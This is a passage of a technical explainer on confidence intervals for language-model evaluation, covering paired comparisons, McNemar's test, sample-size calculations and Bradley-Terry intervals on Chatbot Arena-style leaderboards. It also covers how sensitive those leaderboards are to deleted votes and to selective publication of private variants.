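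Zero-width intervals, which occur when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, explain much of the shortfall. When true accuracies are uniformly distributed, every number of correct answers from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so a fraction $2/(n+1)$ of data sets produce these intervals. That is half of the data sets with 3 items and 2% of those with 100. Zero-width intervals therefore account for about 2 points of the 2.5-point shortfall at 100 items. They would almost never occur on a 100-item benchmark where models score between 50% and 80%.

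Bowyer and colleagues then tested three harder cases:

- **Clustered items.** Each cluster had its own accuracy, which varied around the model's overall accuracy. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage on small data sets. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters did so at every size. The simulated clustering was strong, with an average ρ of about 0.6, well above the values for RACE-H and MGSM.
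- **Paired comparisons.** Two models answered the same items, and their answers were usually positively correlated. For small data sets, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference in accuracy had coverage well below the intended level.
- **F1 scores.** F1 combines precision and recall, and equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where the letters count true positives, false positives and false negatives. The bootstrap's coverage was consistently too low. The Bayesian alternative adds one to each of the four outcome counts, draws 2,000 sets of proportions from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, and computes F1 for each.

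These experiments favour the Bayesian method in one respect. If the true accuracies come from the prior that the method assumes, its 95% intervals will contain the truth 95% of the time on average, at any sample size. This follows from the definition of a credible interval, so the result was almost guaranteed in the main experiments. Averaging can also hide low coverage at particular accuracies.

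Bowyer and colleagues answer this with tests that kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, so that the prior was wrong. The Bayesian intervals for a single model became too wide rather than too narrow, but less so as the number of items grew. Tests with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95% gave broadly similar results. I would give no extra weight to the Bayesian method's near-perfect coverage in the main experiments. The normal approximation's failure is real, though, since the Wilson interval, which has no prior, did much better on the same data.

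In the paired comparisons, the Bayesian and normal-approximation intervals had very similar coverage when the two models were equally accurate, and the Bayesian advantage appeared only as the accuracy gap widened. The choice of method therefore matters less for closely matched models than the main experiment suggests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta-Bernoulli intervals for a single accuracy, and Bayesian intervals for comparisons, clustered items and metrics such as F1. They decline to give a minimum number of items for the normal approximation, because that number depends on the data. They suggest using the alternatives for benchmarks of any size, since they do no worse on large ones. This advice is easy to follow for a single accuracy, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

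### Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators usually want to know whether one model is better than another. If both models answer the same items, they tend to find the same ones difficult, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. It works with the difference between the two scores on each item, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)=\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)$$

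The more the models' scores rise and fall together, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance of the difference. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends paired analysis wherever practical.

The paired bootstrap does the same thing by resampling:

1. Draw $n$ items with replacement.
2. Compute both models' scores on those same items, and subtract one from the other.
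3. Repeat thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, credit the method to Philipp Koehn's 2004 work on machine translation. The method also works for metrics computed over the whole test set, such as BLEU.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
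|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 68 | 12 |
| **A wrong** | 5 | 15 |

On the same 100 questions, model A scores 80% and model B 73%, a difference of 7 points. The score difference per question is +1 on 12 questions, −1 on 5 and 0 on 83, so the variance of these differences is $0.17 - 0.07^2 = 0.165$. The standard error is 4.1 points, and the 95% interval is about −1 to +15 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing would combine the two models' separate standard errors as $\sqrt{4.0^2+4.4^2} = 6.0$ points and get an interval of about −5 to +19 points.

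The gain from pairing depends on the correlation between the models' scores, which is 0.54 in this example. The gain was smaller in *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 403 Earth-science tasks for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Qwen3.5-35B by 19.3 points on a measure of tool use, with a paired bootstrap interval of 17.2 to 21.4. Combining the models' separate intervals as if they were independent would widen the interval from ±2.1 to about ±2.5 points.

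The wider interval from an unpaired comparison is safer for claiming that one model is better, but not for claiming that two models are level, because it is more likely to include zero. Some evaluators treat the unpaired interval as the cautious choice. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), for example, uses a paired bootstrap to compare two models on 2,000 questions but ignores the pairing in other comparisons, on the grounds that a wider interval is safer.

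### Why overlapping intervals don't show a tie

Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the paired interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss a difference. Suppose the example had 400 questions with the same proportions. Model A's interval would be 76% to 84% and model B's 69% to 77%, which overlap, but the paired interval for the difference would be 3 to 11 points.

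Even without pairing, checking whether two separate 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference. The intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds $1.96(SE_A+SE_B)$, but an unpaired comparison only requires a gap of $1.96\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$, which is always smaller. With equal standard errors, the overlap rule requires a gap about 41% larger than necessary. In the 400-question example, even the unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero, at 1 to 13 points.

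An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't show that the models are equal either. The original 100-question comparison is consistent with anything from model B being slightly better to model A being 15 points better. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) labels an interval inconclusive if it includes zero and extends beyond 3 points in either direction. One of its estimates was exactly 0.0 points, but the 90% interval ran from −4.9 to +4.5, so the result was inconclusive. To conclude that two models are practically equal, an evaluator should first decide how large a difference would still be negligible, then check that the whole interval lies within that range.

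Paired comparisons still need to account for clusters. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rightly argues for paired comparisons on its 635 rules, because the models' separate intervals are ±15 to 25 points. But 635 independent rules would give at most about ±4 points, so results within a scenario must be strongly correlated. The paper's paired test still treats the rules as independent. Resampling whole scenarios, and using the same ones for both models, would account for the pairing and the clustering.

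### When few answers differ

In a paired comparison of right-or-wrong answers, only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which is better. If there are few such items, the paired bootstrap is unreliable, even when the benchmark is large.

Suppose that on a 100-question test, model A gets five questions right that model B gets wrong, and B gets none right that A gets wrong. No resample can then put B ahead. The percentile bootstrap gives an interval of 1 to 10 points for A's lead, which appears to show that A is better. But if the models were equally good, each of these five questions would be equally likely to go to either model, and all five would go to the same model 6.25% of the time.

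McNemar's exact test makes this calculation. If only A is right on $b$ items and only B on $c$, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally accurate. For the earlier split of 12 to 5 it is 0.14.

Attia and colleagues treat the exact test as authoritative when fewer than ten answers differ. They fine-tuned four language models on Arabic poetry, proverbs and cultural knowledge, and tested them on sets of 150 to 198 items. In one run, Fanar lost 3.54 points on 198 proverbs after fine-tuning, with an exact p-value of 0.039. These figures imply that it lost eight correct answers and gained one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with the same eight-to-one split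 among only 20 items. The difference in accuracy is then 35 points rather than 3.5, but the p-value is the same because the test ignores items on which both versions agree.

The threshold of ten is a convention. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, uses the exact test below 25 disagreements. Comparisons often have few disagreements. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, one set of 114 comparisons had a median of 18 disagreements, and 20 of the comparisons had fewer than ten.

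The exact test is safer but less sensitive. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five paired tests on simulated data sets of 500 items. All five, including the paired bootstrap, had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. In cases where the standard large-sample test should detect a real difference 80% of the time, the bootstrap detected it 79% of the time and the exact test 76%. The bootstrap is therefore a reasonable choice with 500 items and plenty of disagreements between the models.

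For smaller test sets, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against the bootstrap. In simulations of paired right-or-wrong scores, no bootstrap method reached its intended coverage even at 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval instead, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the normal approximation. For the five-to-zero split, this interval runs from −0.1 to +9.9 points and so includes zero, in line with the exact test. If two models agreed on all 100 questions, it would be ±2.7 points, while the paired bootstrap interval would have zero width.

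The Bonett-Price interval also had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method, which Arawjo found deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The Bayesian method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. It probably deteriorates because fewer candidates fit well enough to get much weight as the data accumulate.

### How many items a comparison needs

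An evaluator can estimate before running a test whether it has enough items to detect a difference worth knowing about. Miller gives a formula for the required number:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. The variance $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the models' expected scores varies from item to item. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies between runs of the same item, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

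Miller's example assumes that $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and that there is no variation between runs. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 969 items, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, the example contains a slip, because two models with uniformly distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5, as Miller describes, would have $\omega^2 = 1/12$ and require about 727 items. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3.

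The assumption of no variation between runs matters more. It suits tests that score a model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer. If the evaluator samples one right-or-wrong answer per item, with $\sigma_A^2=\sigma_B^2=1/6$ as in Miller's next example, detecting the same 3-point difference requires about 3,900 items.

With a test set of 198 items, increasing the number of answers per item from 1 to 10 cuts the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers per item would reduce it only to about 6.6 points, whereas 1,980 different items, each answered once, would reduce it to about 4.2.

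Kotawala applied a similar calculation to five open-weight models on four benchmarks, which gave 40 pairs of scores. For 11 of these pairs, the benchmark had too few items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. The 11 included every pair with a gap of 2 points or less and no pair with a gap above 5 points. This standard is stricter than statistical significance, since it requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors rather than 1.96. Kotawala also found that an unpaired formula gives about twice the necessary number of items, but wrongly attributed that formula to Miller, whose version already subtracts the covariance between the models.

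Clustering can greatly increase the number of questions needed to detect a gap between two models. On one MMLU-Pro leaderboard, 6.6 points separated fourth place from fifth. Kotawala calculated that detecting this gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 if the benchmark's 14 subjects were treated as random clusters. The benchmark has only 12,032 questions. The larger figure matters only for claims about a new selection of subjects.

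## Confidence intervals for Elo and Bradley-Terry leaderboards

Chatbot Arena compares many models using questions that have no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, two models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response or declares a tie before seeing the models' names. Each vote is called a battle, and a statistical model turns the battles into one score per model. LMSYS, the academic group that launched the site in 2023, has since changed how it calculates both the scores and their confidence intervals. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

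### Elo scores and the order of battles

The first leaderboard, published in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes using the Elo system from chess. Elo predicts that model A, with rating $R_A$, beats model B with probability

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. After each battle, A's rating changes to $R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The constant $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating.

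Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose models A and B start with equal ratings and $K$ is 32. If A wins the first five battles and B wins the next five, B finishes 50 points ahead. Elo gives later battles more weight, which suits chess players because their strength changes over time, but most language models stay the same after release.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 describes how the site first dealt with Elo's dependence on vote order. It shuffled the votes 1,000 times, computed Elo ratings for each order, and combined the results into a stable score. It also used the spread of the 1,000 ratings as a confidence interval, which LMSYS later judged too wide. The spread measured how much the rating from a single pass through the votes could vary, but the published score combined 1,000 passes and varied much less.

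More votes would not have narrowed these intervals. When two evenly matched models battle only each other with $K=4$, each result's effect on the rating gap halves about every 60 battles. After the first few hundred battles, the gap from a single pass through the votes therefore has a standard deviation of about 26 points, whether there are 1,000 votes or 100,000.

### Bradley-Terry scores and their bootstrap

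In the same update, LMSYS replaced these ratings with Bradley-Terry scores, which use the same win probabilities but assume that each model's strength is fixed. Model $i$ has a score $\xi_i$ and beats model $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i-\xi_j)}}$$

The fitted scores are those that make all the observed results most probable together. They maximize the log-likelihood

$$\sum_t \left[y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

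where $y_t$ is 1 if the first model won battle $t$ and 0 if it lost, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of that win. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The order of the terms makes no difference to the sum. Because only differences between scores matter, the site fixes the scale with a reference model and multiplies by $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ to get Elo points.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each language model's strength is fixed, so different versions need separate scores. When LMSYS split its combined GPT-4 entry into two versions, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152.

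The bootstrap for these scores resamples battles:

1. Draw as many battles as there are in the data, with replacement.
2. Refit all the models' scores together.
3. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each model's score.

The refit must include every model, because a model's score depends on its opponents' strength. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and A wins 550 of 1,000 battles with no ties. A's fitted lead is $400\log_{10}(550/450)$, or about 35 points. In 95% of resamples, A wins between about 519 and 581 battles, so the interval for its lead is roughly 13 to 57 points.

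Small leads take many battles to establish. A model with a 5-point lead over another wins 50.7% of their battles, and narrowing the interval on that lead to ±5 points would take about 18,500 battles between the two.

### Sandwich standard errors

A formula can replace the resampling. The usual standard error for a Bradley-Terry score assumes that the model's win probabilities are exactly right, which is doubtful for human preferences. For example, people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The sandwich standard error remains valid in large samples without that assumption. It uses the matrix

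$$\hat V=H^{-1}GH^{-1}$$

where $H$ averages $p_t(1-p_t)\,x_tx_t^\top$ over battles and $G$ averages $(y_t-p_t)^2\,x_tx_t^\top$. The vector $x_t$ is +1 for the first model in the battle, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, with one model's score held fixed. The standard error of a score is the square root of its diagonal entry in $\hat V$ divided by the number of battles. $H$ contains the variance that the model predicts, while $G$ contains the squared errors that actually occurred. If the model is right, the two matrices agree in large samples and the formula reduces to the usual one.

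The choice of formula matters when there are ties. Suppose A has 400 wins, 300 losses and 300 ties, which again gives it 55% of the points and a 35-point lead. The usual formula still gives a standard error of 11.0 points. But a tie scores 0.5, close to the predicted 0.55, so the actual errors are smaller and the sandwich formula gives 9.2. A bootstrap that keeps ties as ties gives nearly the same result.

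Chiang, Zheng and colleagues compared sandwich intervals with the pivot bootstrap, which subtracts the resampled errors from the estimate (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). On 213,576 real votes, the two kinds of interval often looked the same. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones. In simulations, the widths matched almost perfectly and coverage was close to the intended level. Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples.

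The simulations generated independent battles from the Bradley-Terry model itself, so they are better evidence for choosing between the two methods than for either method's coverage on real votes. The test on real votes used the scores fitted to the full data set as the "true" scores.

### Arena's current method

The site's public code kept using the bootstrap for some time after that paper. LMArena has since released Arena-Rank, the open-source package behind its leaderboards, which uses closed-form intervals instead. LMArena doesn't name the formula, but it is probably the sandwich. The closed-form intervals, together with other changes, make the calculation more than 30 times faster than the old code.

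Arena-Rank also reweights battles, because the site deliberately shows some models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues explain that weighting each battle by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability makes the scores estimate what they would be if every pair were compared equally often.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and says that models typically get more. If a model had 1,000 votes, no ties, and evenly matched opponents whose scores were already well established, its interval would extend about 22 points on either side of its score.

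### Turning score intervals into ranks

Chiang and colleagues gave each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. This is the best rank consistent with the intervals, so several models could share first place.

On November 14, 2025, LMArena announced a new way of reporting ranks. It now gives each model a raw rank, which is its place in order of score, and a rank spread from best to worst. The best rank uses the old rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above this model's lower limit. The scores and their intervals did not change.

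Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Score interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1494 to 1506 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1483 to 1497 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1474 to 1486 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 1455 to 1465 | 4 | 4 |

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule A and C are tied because both could be second, even though A's whole score interval lies above C's. Rank spreads are useful for showing where one model could stand, but score intervals are better for comparing two models. An interval for the difference between their scores, computed from the same refits, is better still, because requiring the two score intervals not to overlap is too strict.

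A rank also depends on every model's score. If 20 models have independent 95% intervals, all 20 contain their true scores only 36% of the time. The simple Bonferroni correction raises this to 95% by giving each model a 99.75% interval, which is 54% wider. Chiang and colleagues instead used a joint confidence region based on the chi-square distribution. For 20 models, projecting that region onto each model's score gives intervals 2.8 times as wide as the ordinary ones. They acknowledged that this method is conservative and reported the ordinary intervals as well.

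The bootstrap provides a less conservative correction. In each resample, an analyst divides every model's error by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima then replaces 1.96 for all the models. This method accounts for the correlations between their scores.

Arena announced no such correction for its rank spreads, so they don't come with a 95% guarantee for the whole leaderboard. The strict overlap check partly makes up for this. If 20 models were equally good, with independent and equally precise scores, a given pair's intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. But there are 190 pairs, so on average about one pair would appear to differ.

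### Neighbours that the data cannot separate

Smaller leaderboards can have much wider intervals. Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Duel*, ran a tournament in which each coding agent adds a feature to a real program, hides a bug in it, and challenges the other to repair it. An agent here is a model combined with a harness, the software that gives it tools and runs its commands. Eleven agents played 50 matches of 30 turns each. The October 2026 results put these six at the top, with scores in the original logarithmic units:

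| Agent | Won–drawn–lost | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 8–1–1 | +2.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | 8–0–2 | +2.46 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 5–3–1 | +2.13 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, mini-swe-agent | 5–2–2 | +1.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 5–1–3 | +1.50 |
| GLM-5.2, mini-swe-agent | 4–2–3 | +1.19 |

Minn and colleagues resampled the matches 1,000 times and described all six models as one broad leading group. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek is equivalent to 56 Elo points, but their confidence intervals overlap. Kimi is ahead because it lost one fewer match, even though DeepSeek won a larger share of its turns at both hiding and repairing bugs.

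With so few matches, some resamples contain almost no losses for a strong agent, so its fitted score becomes very large. A competitor that wins every match has no finite Bradley-Terry score. In a smaller tournament between three harnesses, the leader scored +0.73, with an interval of −0.25 to +5.56.

### Battles that are not independent

Resampling individual battles treats them as independent, but battles can share a voter, a prompt or a task. In SWE-Duel, each agent gives all its opponents the same set of bugs, so a poor set hurts that agent in every match.

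Chatbot Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by January 2024, an average of 2.7 votes per user. A heavy user who consistently prefers long answers, for example, will repeatedly favour the same models. A cluster bootstrap would resample users, keeping each user's votes together. How much this would widen Arena's intervals depends on how unevenly votes are spread among users and how consistent each user's preferences are.

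In *What Proves You Wrong*, a benchmark published in August 2026, Wang, Yuan and colleagues measured how shared prompts affect confidence intervals. They asked four models to propose a testable research idea from each of 200 sets of papers. Another model judged every pair of proposals from the same set, which gave 1,200 comparisons. Each proposal appeared in three comparisons, so an unusually good one could win all three. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%.

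The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples under either method, which is unsurprising because the smallest gap between neighbouring models was 0.52 and each interval extended only about 0.14 either side of the estimate. On a leaderboard with closely matched models, making the intervals 27% wider could easily change whether two models appear to differ.

The judge's sensitivity to presentation order mattered more here. The judge compared each pair of proposals twice, once in each order, and the ranking used only the 950 comparisons with the same winner both times. Counting the other 250 as ties left the ranking unchanged, but assigning them in the least favourable way could swap first place with second and third with fourth.

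### Deleting the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In one Chatbot Arena data set, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

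Trying every pair of votes would take too long, so the method estimates each vote's effect on the gap between two models. It removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refits the scores to check the result. Any change in ranking it reports is therefore real, though it can miss smaller sets of votes that would have the same effect.

The most influential votes are usually upsets, because a vote moves the scores in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. In the two deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

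The bootstrap measures how much the scores would vary with another random set of votes. A resample omits any two particular votes about 14% of the time, but it also omits or repeats thousands of others, whose effects largely cancel. Worst-case deletion chooses votes whose effects all go in the same direction. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

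Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small fraction of a large data set. Suppose two models fight 57,477 battles with no ties. A lead is significant at the 5% level if one model wins about 470 more battles than the other, and deleting slightly more than 470 of its wins, or 0.8% of the data, reverses the order. For a barely significant lead, this fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of battles $n$ grows. So a ranking that reverses when a small fraction of the votes is deleted doesn't in itself show that the confidence interval is wrong.

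Huang and colleagues repeated the test on rankings that use bootstrap intervals. In these rankings, a model shares first place if no other model clearly beats it. The researchers counted any change in the group sharing first place as a change at the top.

| Leaderboard, with human votes | Votes | Deletions to change the top score | Deletions to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
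| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Using the intervals raised the number from 2 to 29 votes on Chatbot Arena, still only 0.05% of the total, but lowered it on Search Arena. A model can join the top group once its interval touches the leader's, without overtaking any other model, so these changes are often less serious than a change of leader.

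Worst-case deletion is most relevant when someone might manipulate the votes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings. The bootstrap can't measure that risk because it resamples the recorded votes as if they were an honest random sample.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

A leaderboard can also mislead if developers test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

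Each score includes random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical variants, each with a standard error of 11 points. The highest score will be about 22 points too high on average. Its 95% interval will contain the true score only about half the time, because it misses whenever any of the 27 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high.

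As with leaked questions, resampling doesn't reveal the inflation, because the winner's votes contain no trace of the 26 variants that the developer discarded.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the best score exploits this noise.

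Arena's criticism of the simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. If the variants really differ in quality, part of the gain comes from selecting a better model rather than from statistical bias.

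Arena itself estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is plausible for identical variants, because the expected bias would be about 14 points without ties, and ties would reduce it. Even 11 points would be enough to change the order of closely matched models.

Arena also rejects the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. Its April 2026 policy still allows developers to test multiple variants privately. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

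New votes reduce the bias because they were not used to choose the variant. But combining 2,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. Calculating the published score from the new votes alone would remove this bias, but the interval would be wider at first.
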